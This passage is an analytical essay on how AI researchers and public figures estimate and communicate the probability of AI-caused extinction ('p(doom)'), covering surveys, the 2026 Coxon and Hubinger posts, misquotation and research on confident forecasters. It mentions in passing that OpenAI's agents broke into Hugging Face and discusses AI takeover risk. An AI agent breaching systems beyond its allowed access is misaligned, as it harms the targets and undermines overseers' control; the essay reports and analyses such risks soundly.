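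Nearly everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it. Grace and colleagues report that 27% of respondents to the 2022 survey dropped out before the end, so AI Impacts' defence is stronger for the later survey. The results for extinction were similar in both years, though, which suggests that the people who dropped out in 2022 didn't distort them much.

Dietterich can't be the only researcher who declined to take part because of his opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they feared the consequences of such research, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts thinks people with reasons like these could make up about 10% of non-respondents, but doubts the figure is that high. If it is, and none of these people would have given a probability of 10% or more, while the other non-respondents resembled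 the respondents, then the true share of researchers giving such a probability would be 43% instead of 47%.

That proviso is the weak point, because nobody knows what the majority who didn't respond think. The 5% median among people who had barely considered the subject is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence about people who find such questions pointless, since they may be missing from every group. AI Impacts suggests offering some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents give different answers. This would be a much better test than its informal 2022 comparison of invitations with different logos, which found no clear effect.

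Correcting for participation bias could plausibly reduce the share of researchers whose estimate is 10% or more from about half to about a third. Many more researchers would still hold such an estimate than have announced one, so participation bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL survey seems to contradict ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, while 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure for existential risk a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

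The exact figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading and coding thousands of them by hand, and says the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. The team put 4.0% of answers under "alignment and control", 2.0% under "advanced AI" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". With existential risk, these add up to at most 10.4% of answers, and probably less, because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Not all of these people had extinction in mind. One answer under "alignment and control" was about relying on AI for important decisions without knowing whether its aims match ours.

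Being most worried about something is different from thinking it likely or possible. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and be certain that AI is already spreading false information. If she can name only one worry, she may well choose the certain one. Similarly, ESPAI's respondents gave a median of 5% or 10% for extinction, but when they rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, false information came first, with 86% calling for "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

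The 3% is still a reason to doubt the 5%. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who took that literally would need an unusual view of misinformation to worry about it more than about extinction. Perhaps she worries more about what is near and vivid, as Loewenstein and colleagues would expect. Or perhaps her 5% was never a firm belief, only a small number that seemed a polite answer to a serious question. The UCL survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second would also help explain why so few researchers talk about their estimates.

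In Field's survey of 111 people, mostly academic researchers, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two answers can be consistent, because whether a risk is "overstated" depends on what one thinks other people are saying about it. A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% could agree that the risk is overstated because she has heard somebody claim 99%.

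Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI risk, but they made up only about 9% of the sample. Academics agreed slightly more strongly than the full sample that researchers should be concerned, so the safety researchers don't account for the high level of agreement. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond.

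### What people will sign

Open letters give some idea of what researchers will say under their own names. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI systems and asked companies not to retaliate against employees who criticise them over risks. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

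Those six clearly had something to say that they didn't want to say openly, but they had more to fear than a colleague's disapproval. An employer can dismiss people or sue them, and OpenAI had recently been criticized for exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they disparaged the company. A professor who keeps quiet about her p(doom) has no such agreement. We also can't tell from thirteen people how common the fear was, since the letter was likely to attract people who had clashed with their employers.

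The letter didn't ask anyone for a probability. Neel Nanda signed it under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, though he refused to give an interviewer a p(doom). Researchers can evidently be open about their concern without giving a p(doom), so counting only those who give one publicly will underestimate how many are publicly worried.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, launched with the signatures of more than 1,100 AI company employees. By then, concern about the pace of AI development was no secret within the industry. A letter like this can overcome the problem of the ten researchers. If the organisers collect signatures before publishing any, a person who would never speak first can join hundreds of others on the same day. By the time Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, his colleagues knew that many people in the industry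 wanted a change.

A signature on a letter still reveals little about how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Somebody might sign a letter about the pace of AI development because she puts extinction at 40%, or because she puts it at 1% and worries about jobs, or because rushed work exhausts her. ESPAI's respondents treated danger and pace as separate questions. Only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would.

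Once most of a team has signed, social pressure may also lead a member who disagrees to add her name. This would be preference falsification too, though people usually suspect it of employees who are worried, not of those who aren't. More than a thousand signatures make it hard to believe that worried employees feel unable to speak, and easier to believe that unworried employees in some offices feel that way.

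### Asking researchers to guess what colleagues think

A direct test of pluralistic ignorance would compare researchers' own p(doom) figures with their guesses at their colleagues', but no published survey appears to have collected both. ESPAI, the UCL survey and Field all asked researchers about their own views of the danger.

The closest evidence on this question comes from a survey by Michael and colleagues. In May and June 2022, they asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the field would agree, with answers in ranges of 20 percentage points. Some guesses were far off. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but respondents expected 47% to agree on average. And 82% wanted their field to take more from areas such as linguistics and cognitive science, while the average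 guess was 53%.

The guesses were much better on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person across most tasks. About 58% agreed that understanding AGI's benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and guesses about how others would answer were similarly split. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers knew their field was divided.

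In the same survey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The paper's discussion of this result mentions no misjudgement like the one it describes for scaling, so any average error in predicting that share was probably modest. This is evidence against the idea that many researchers are secretly worried and each think they are alone. It doesn't show whether they misjudge one another's p(doom), because a researcher could call a catastrophe "plausible" whether she puts it at 1% or 40%. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer researchers had been asked about the subject.

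An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. On government regulation of NLP, 41% agreed and the average guess was about right, but 31% of respondents thought that no more than a fifth of the field would agree. Someone who underestimates agreement this much might keep quiet about regulation even if the average guess is accurate. Confidence did not indicate accuracy, as respondents who felt completely certain of their guesses were off by 21 percentage points on average, slightly more than any other group.

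AI Impacts could add the missing question to its next survey by asking respondents, after they give their own probability, to guess the group's median answer. It could pay for accurate guesses, since it would know the median once the survey closed. It could also ask what number respondents would give on a conference stage. If the median private answer were 5%, the median guess 1% and the median stage answer 1%, researchers would be underestimating their colleagues' worry and planning to hide their own.

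Low response rates would complicate this test as well. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict the views of the whole field, but could compare the predictions only with the views of the 5% who responded. Academics made up 73% of respondents, and 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry. Respondents whose guesses on that question were too low for the sample may have been right about the field. Similarly, if worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey about AI, accurate guesses about the field's p(doom) would look too low, and researchers could appear to be hiding their worry from one another.

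## Catastrophe probabilities that named people have published

News reports about p(doom) tend to repeat the numbers of the same few famous people. Unlike anonymous survey answers, each of these figures can be traced to a particular person and occasion. But these people weren't answering the same question, and listing their numbers together can make them seem to agree more than they do.

*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a September 2026 Axios news report, says that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. It adds that Elon Musk put "the risk" as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

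However, in an earlier interview quoted by Fortune, Hinton said there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". People might survive a takeover. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions one possible future in which they become the machines' pets. If Hinton thought that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, his figure for extinction would be 5–10%. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" is even vaguer than "take over".

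Hinton has also put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, according to *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's report on a public interview. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), another Axios article, also covers the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs. The table uses the speakers' own words where a report quotes them.

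| Speaker | Occasion | Number | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Broadcast interview, by July 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems "will take over" | None given |
| Hinton | Public interview with Nicholas Thompson | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| Amodei | Axios event, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Musk | Cited by Axios, September 2026 | About 20% | "p(doom)" | None given |
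| Yampolskiy | Cited by Axios, September 2026 | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | None given |
| LeCun | Post on X, by September 2026 | None | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Post on X, 8 September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" |

Only Hubinger's entry gives both the event and the time span in the speaker's own words. Axios doesn't quote Musk or Yampolskiy, so readers can't tell what either meant by doom.

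Most of the numbers are round, which suggests rough judgements. Yampolskiy's 99.99% looks more exact. Taken literally, it gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 1 in 100 at 99%. He may have meant that, or he may have wanted a stronger way to say "almost certainly". LeCun's comparison is hard to convert into a number because it depends on how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

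### How Hinton explains his number

Hinton didn't always give a number. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he was asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", adding only that it was "not inconceivable".

In the interview that Fortune quotes, he said the chance of a takeover was very likely between 1% and 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on this. He offered 10–20% as a "wild guess". TechSpot prints the same remark without the words "sort of", which makes it sound slightly firmer. Scribner reports that in August 2026 he gave CNN the same range and said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

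His range stayed the same while AI became far more capable. Good and bad news may have balanced out in his mind, or he may have kept repeating a range he was used to giving. It may also have been a gut feeling from the start, with no calculation behind it to update.

Hinton introduced his estimate of 10–20% by saying that he was in "the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". Their agreement is some evidence that the figure is reasonable if they reached it separately, but if one of them moved towards the other, a list that includes both partly counts the same opinion twice.

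A person's own view is what she would conclude from the arguments alone. Her adjusted view also allows for what other well-informed people think. A scientist in Hinton's position might reach 50% by his own reasoning, notice that colleagues he respects think the danger is much smaller, and settle on 15%. He could honestly give either number if he said which it was. The 15% is his credence, because it is what he believes after considering everything he knows, including his colleagues' opinions. But a listener who hears only "15%" won't learn how alarming he finds the arguments.

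Averaging published estimates can be misleading when researchers have adjusted them toward earlier ones. Suppose four researchers would put the risk at 10%, 50%, 50% and 50% on their own reasoning, an average of 40%. They publish in that order, and each one after the first reports the midpoint between her own view and the average of the estimates already published. They report 10%, 30%, 35% and 37.5%, which average about 28%. This average is lower because the first researcher's estimate also pulled down the other three. All four reported honestly, and those who adjusted may have improved their own forecasts by doing so.

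### Two posts in one evening

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes him as a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces his posts. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he did not give a probability.

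Minutes later Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and gave his own estimate of the probability as over 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with human intentions.

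Hubinger wrote "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" when giving his probability. Financial Express pointed out that the estimate was his own, not an official Anthropic forecast. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He didn't give a number. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Marks's post as further proof that the companies are behaving recklessly.

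Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves. This is consistent with his 10%, because a danger can be small today and large over ten years. Anthropic also called the present risk low in its risk report, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later reviewed it. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the present risk was low.

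The posts spread far beyond the people who normally discuss p(doom). Axios reported 110 million views for Coxon's first post. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) put the figure above 150 million on 10 September. Three days later, paddo put it at 169 million, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. X can count the same person several times, so fewer people than that saw the post. Forlini suggests that people were more willing to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. Coxon also gave a series of interviews, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

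Readers outside the industry may have understood the number differently than Hubinger's colleagues did. Axios says that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It likens the public's reaction to that of someone hearing Boeing's head of safety say before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### How the 10% changed as people repeated it

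CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept Hubinger's "more than" in its headline. Other outlets changed his claim, often in small ways:

- The headline of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* drops "more than". The summary above the article says "this decade", while the article itself says "next decade".
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also gives exactly 10% and adds the condition "without proper safeguards".
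- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly, then describes it as a forecast for 2030.
- Briefly's *Shut It Down* calls Hubinger a former Anthropic researcher, although he still worked there.
- By December, L’Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* was attributing the 10% to Coxon.

Some of these changes matter. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% by September 2036 adds up to only about 4% by the end of 2030, and reaching 10% by then would require a yearly risk more than twice as high. Maxwell's condition instead makes the overall risk lower than the stated figure. If safeguards have a 50% chance of arriving and would remove the danger completely, a 10% risk without them is a 5% risk overall.

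The mix-up over dates probably arose because Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger "within the next decade". Even Shendruk, who argues that such numbers aren't data and sound more scientific than they are, moved the deadline by about six years. Anyone who wants to know whether a speaker's number has changed therefore has to check the original wording, because a journalist may have introduced the change.

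### Candour, blunder or marketing

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, had argued that Anthropic's warnings were part of a "regulatory capture agenda" to burden smaller competitors with rules. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another theory, that companies call for a slower pace because they want to spend less on a race that nobody can win.

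Newport, a computer scientist, takes the researchers' beliefs more seriously but thinks they come from an ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

Coxon had already denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he said his colleagues' fears and pleas for regulation were "completely genuine". His testimony is some evidence, since he had worked with these people and no longer had an employer to please. But he knew only some of them well, and his own warning depended on readers believing that their fears were real.

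In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke makes a stronger case for candour by pointing out that people in the field have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s. Anthropic didn't exist then, so it's hard to believe that somebody invented the fear for the share sale. This doesn't show that 10% is Hubinger's credence, though, because a person can be sincerely afraid and still choose a number for its effect.

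Hubinger's post would be unusual marketing, since he writes that his employer, Anthropic, has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. A cynic could answer that the admission makes Anthropic's technology sound powerful and its staff sound honest. But a cynic could explain almost any post as marketing, because if Hubinger had said 1%, that could have been called reassurance for investors.

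Amodei's response doesn't settle the matter. paddo quotes him as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and reports that he also published a plan to keep building. A chief executive might respond this way because he shared the fear or because he was making the best of an employee's blunder.

Some of these explanations can be true together. Hubinger may have reported what he believed, embarrassed his employer by doing so, and helped it sell shares. Whether companies profit from alarm is separate from whether an employee means what he says. Any number he gave friends or colleagues before he had a large public audience would help show his motive.

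Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things carefully in the press to sound sensible, while he hears the same people "express fear privately". If he is right, some published statements understate what the speakers believe. But he named nobody and gave no private numbers. Someone who says 10% in an interview and "I'm terrified" in private may believe the probability is 10% both times, since a 10% chance that everyone dies is terrifying.

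Critics complained that Coxon had revealed little. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that he had exposed no specific wrongdoing. Forlini shared some of this frustration but thought Coxon had shown he was serious by giving up his Anthropic shares. But on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares went on sale, Zvi's *AI #195* listed the news that Coxon "pledges to donate his equity". This could refer to shares from his time at OpenAI, or it could mean that he had kept more of his Anthropic equity than the September reports suggested.

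### Warnings without a number

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, backed the warning the next day as he joined the company's board and its safety committee. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Zvi's *AI #194* reports that by 12 November Christiano was speaking of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

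The second statement sounds more urgent and at least gives a time span. But readers can't tell whether he had become more worried, because "meaningful" and "material" could each mean 2% or 20%. If he had said 5% in September and 15% in November, they would know his stated estimate had tripled.

In the same newsletter, Zvi predicts that if the world gets through 2027 unchanged, some people will say that anyone who warned about that year is discredited. He thinks those who gave warnings should lose some credibility, but not much. The same would be true of Hubinger's forecast. Suppose a reader thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, she should lower her probability that Hubinger was right from 50% to about 47%, though the public may well judge him more harshly.

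In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) also takes the danger seriously without giving a figure at the outset. He agreed to advise a new institute on the mathematics of AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He specifies that he means extinction caused by AI, and argues that cutting its probability by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. That calculation works whether the total risk is 1% or 50%, so someone without a p(doom) can still use it to decide whether the work is worthwhile.

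### A number as a badge

Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his comparison of p(doom) to an astrological sign on long experience. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he recalls spending two decades telling people not to trade made-up AI arrival dates at parties. Just as they seemed to listen, he writes, they invented p(doom), which he thinks fills "the same psychological role". He regards both as markers of personal identity, though he finds p(doom) slightly more sensible.

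Asking people for their P(doom) can become a ritual. Liron Shapira hosts a show called *Doom Debates*, and the contents list for his episode *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity* prints "What's Your P(Doom)?" with a trademark sign each time he asks a guest. Sophie, one of two laid-off Hollywood producers on the episode, says at another point that she thinks people will die but that AI won't wipe everyone out. Her statement makes clear which disaster she expects, which a percentage alone would not.

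It is harder to show that people choose their numbers to fit in. If they do, people in the same group should give similar numbers, as the five MIRI employees in the 2021 survey, whose answers averaged 80%, may have done. But people also join groups they already agree with, and colleagues hear the same arguments. It would be better evidence if someone changed her number soon after changing her friends and could not name an argument that had persuaded her. Even then, she might have forgotten the argument and remembered only the conclusion.

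The best reason to ask for a number is that it exposes disagreements that words hide. Two people can both say they take AI risk very seriously when one thinks catastrophe is likely and the other thinks it is a remote possibility worth some research. In a debate on Shapira's show, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%. Those numbers make it much easier to see why they want different policies, and it doesn't matter much whether Tegmark really means 85% or 95%. Even a number used as a badge can be informative if it tells listeners which of two very different views a person holds.

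Published probabilities are less informative when they are close together. Yudkowsky objects that people with the same p(doom) may have wildly different ideas about how AI will develop, and that the useful probabilities depend on what people do. For example, one researcher may put the risk at 60% if companies race and 5% if governments slow them down, and think there is an 80% chance that governments will. Her p(doom) is then 16%. A colleague may think the risk is 16% whatever governments do. Both would report the same number, but only she has a strong reason to campaign for a slowdown.

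Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. That question would immediately distinguish these two researchers. But commenters on the thread point out that it doesn't specify which government would carry out the policy, or how small the remaining risk must be for extinction to count as prevented. One person might mean a policy that leaves a 1% risk and another a policy that leaves 50%, so they would still need probabilities to find out whether they agree.

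## Reputational rewards and penalties for high and low numbers

A person who publishes a p(doom) can gain or lose followers, funding and colleagues' respect long before anyone could check the number. Listeners who can't check it have to judge the person by something else, such as how sure she sounds.

### Advisers whom nobody can check

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, came close to reproducing an unscored probability in a laboratory. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser then gave a ten-pound range and his confidence in it, which averaged about 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. Some advisers were right about all five photographs, and others were wrong about all five.

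The 131 participants who never learned whether their adviser was right gave confident advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54 and unconfident ones 3.20. They also moved their own guesses 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer, but 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. The advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on either measure.

Another 120 participants found out after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and they gave their lowest ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. The rest could give up a prize-draw ticket to find out, and confidence also made them less likely to check. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

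These advisers said how sure they were of an estimate, whereas a p(doom) is itself the probability of an event. Price and Stone (2004), *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, is a closer comparison. In three experiments, students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other's were too extreme. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers predicted the direction of the same number of stocks correctly, but two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Students tended to assume he knew more.

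If people take confidence as a sign of knowledge, they will reward p(doom) estimates far from 50%, whether high or low. Someone who says 5% is as sure of survival as someone who says 95% is of doom, and both may seem more knowledgeable than someone who says 50%. But a listener who thinks of 0% as the normal answer may hear 5% as a hesitant "yes" instead of a confident "no".

### "I'm not sure" and "57%"

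People can dislike a hesitant adviser without disliking uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples in which some advisers said "The Chicago Cubs will win this game", some put "I am not sure, but I think" before it, and others gave the Cubs a 57% chance of winning.

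In experiments on advice, participants thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure. But they rated advice that contained a probability or a range of outcomes at least as highly as a flat prediction, and when choosing between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception was when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", which people disliked. In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were generally at least as likely to adopt an adviser's estimate with a confidence interval as without one.

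The likely reason is that "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, while "57%" describes the game. An expert can know a great deal about baseball and still think a game is nearly even. Lohre (2020) found a similar difference when people judged a leader choosing between two options. They rated him almost a full standard deviation more competent if he said "It is quite uncertain which option has the greater promise" than if he began with "I am quite uncertain".

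These findings are compatible with Price and Stone's, because people may prefer a forecast of 57% to a flat prediction and still be more impressed by a forecast of 85%.

Someone who publishes a p(doom) may therefore have more to gain from leaving out her doubts than from changing the number. Geoffrey Hinton calls his 10–20% a "wild guess", so listeners know it has little basis. People in these experiments would probably have thought more highly of an adviser who said only "There is a 10–20% chance". A junior researcher may not be able to sound as unsure as Hinton, a Nobel laureate, without losing credibility.

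Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation was highly certain. An extreme estimate such as Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% may therefore impress some listeners and put off others.

Overconfident people can lose their advantage when others find out how they performed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants compared a confident and a cautious person before and after learning how well each had done. At first they preferred the confident one. After learning that he had done badly, they thought less of him than of the cautious person if he had put his confidence into words. They still preferred him if he had shown it only through his manner, such as his voice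 or posture. Tenney and colleagues explain that a person can deny having meant anything by a loud voice. The confident person lost this protection when his manner clearly referred to a claim that people could check.

A p(doom) is a claim in words, so it should be easy to punish, but no outcome will expose it.

These experiments show what listeners reward, but they don't show how much speakers change their numbers to earn those rewards. Van Zant (2021) notes that earlier research on overconfidence examined either private judgements or public advice, without comparing the two.

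### Commentators and their audiences

Sports fans can check a prediction the next day, yet confidence seems to attract them more than accuracy does. For *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) collected 1.6 million predictions from Twitter around the 2012 baseball playoffs. They counted a prediction as confident if it used a strong verb, such as "destroy" instead of "beat". They estimated that predicting every game correctly would increase a professional commentator's popularity by about 3.5%, while consistent confidence would increase it by almost 17%. For amateurs the figures were 7% and almost 20%, so the preference for confidence can't come only from television producers.

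The study doesn't show that strong verbs cause people to follow an account. Popular commentators may write more colourfully, and "destroy" may mean a big win rather than a likely one.

Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* says that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for predictions over 20 years, and it quotes a review that said the better-known experts were less reliable. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in an interview about *Expert Political Judgment*, that events to which experts gave a 90% probability happened only about 70% of the time. He thinks a television producer would rather invite someone who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia than someone who thinks things will probably stay the same. He also told WNYC Studios in *The guessing game* that forecasters with one big idea make a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions but have worse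 averages. An audience that remembers only their successes will therefore overrate them.

If producers choose guests in this way, published p(doom) figures could be more extreme than expert opinion as a whole, even if every guest is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 experts hold extreme views and 80 hold moderate ones. A podcast that invites half of the extreme experts and a tenth of the moderate ones will have ten extreme guests and eight moderate ones. Listeners will think more than half of experts hold extreme views, when only a fifth do.

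### What each speaker stands to gain

The rewards for a high or low p(doom) depend on the speaker's position. The table lists plausible gains and costs, not proven motives.

| Speaker | Gain from a high number | Cost of a high number | Gain from a low number | Cost of a low number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory executive | Looks candid, and the product looks powerful | Calls for bans, nervous investors | Reassures customers and investors | Loses the trust of worried staff |
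| Safety researcher | Makes the work seem urgent | Looks like a doomer | Gets a hearing from sceptics | Makes the work seem less necessary |
| Academic critic | Attracts attention by changing sides | Draws attention from present harms | Looks level-headed | Looks complacent after an accident |
| Campaigner | Rouses supporters | Sounds like a crank to others | Sounds moderate | Weakens the case for urgent action |
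| Investor | Makes AI seem more important | Invites rules that reduce profits | Helps to argue against rules | Looks self-serving |
| Politician | Justifies new laws | Sounds remote from everyday concerns | Pleases the industry | Risks blame if something goes wrong |

Executives can get some of the benefits of a warning without naming a high number. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, who in 2023 described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". But his entry in Shendruk's list of p(doom) figures is "above 0%". Dario Amodei's 10–25% is far more specific, and his company has been accused of trying to burden smaller rivals with rules.

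Safety researchers can damage their reputations by publishing other people's high numbers. When AI Impacts reported a median of 5% among AI researchers, critics pointed to its funding from groups that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the research, told Scientific American that she could "probably denounce EA or something". She had come under suspicion even though, as she pointed out, she had written about the arguments against expecting extinction.

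Academic critics often don't give a number. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Altman and the AI researcher Gary Marcus appearing before Congress in 2023, where Altman warned of the dangers of artificial general intelligence and Marcus said it wasn't close "despite all of the media hype". Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's. Refusing to give a number is consistent with this view. It also spares critics from defending even 1%, which could sound like a reason for alarm.

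Campaigners could lose support outside their movement by giving a number that is applauded within it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a crowd of people worried about superintelligence hooting as Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, skated on stage to discuss how to talk to ordinary people about catastrophe. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners will mobilise the public better by talking about harms closer to home, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health.

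Investors have a financial interest in the rules that follow from p(doom) estimates. *Deep Hype* names Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel among those who oppose AI regulation or doubt its value. An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* (2026) says viral warnings could cause trouble for Silicon Valley-backed political funding groups that want few restrictions. Neither source reports anyone's p(doom). Opposition to regulation could be either the result of a low estimate or the motive for stating one.

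A politician can also act on the danger without stating a probability. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". It adds that Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres, so a politician who wants to restrict AI can raise those concerns, which are safer to talk about than extinction.

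### How audiences judge people who warn of extinction

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied the p(doom) figure people were given and asked what they thought of the speaker. Kestin and Soares measured how a public talk changed the audience's estimates, but not whether the audience found Soares competent or honest.

*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, provides weaker evidence from two rounds of focus groups. The script for the first round referred to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and participants regarded the future dangers as conjecture. The second script replaced these references with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the warnings no longer seemed like "fearmongering".

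Engagious changed two things at once, so the improvement might have come from describing a real event or from leaving out three rich men whom people distrust. Focus groups are also small, and their participants influence one another. Still, the result suggests that people who doubt a warning want evidence more than a famous name.

An experiment could give all participants the same biography and interview, but randomly vary the speaker's p(doom) (1%, 10%, 50% or 90%) and whether she is an executive or a professor. Participants would rate her competence and honesty separately, since they might think someone who says 90% is sincere but foolish. Another version could add "I'm not sure, but" to test whether expressing uncertainty hurts her as much as it hurt the baseball advisers.

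### Whether high numbers are marketing

Critics of AI companies often say that talk of extinction helps sell AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides this argument into three claims: such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, and turns attention to future risks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites prominent critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff for the view that talk of extinction distracts people from the economic and computing power a few companies already hold.

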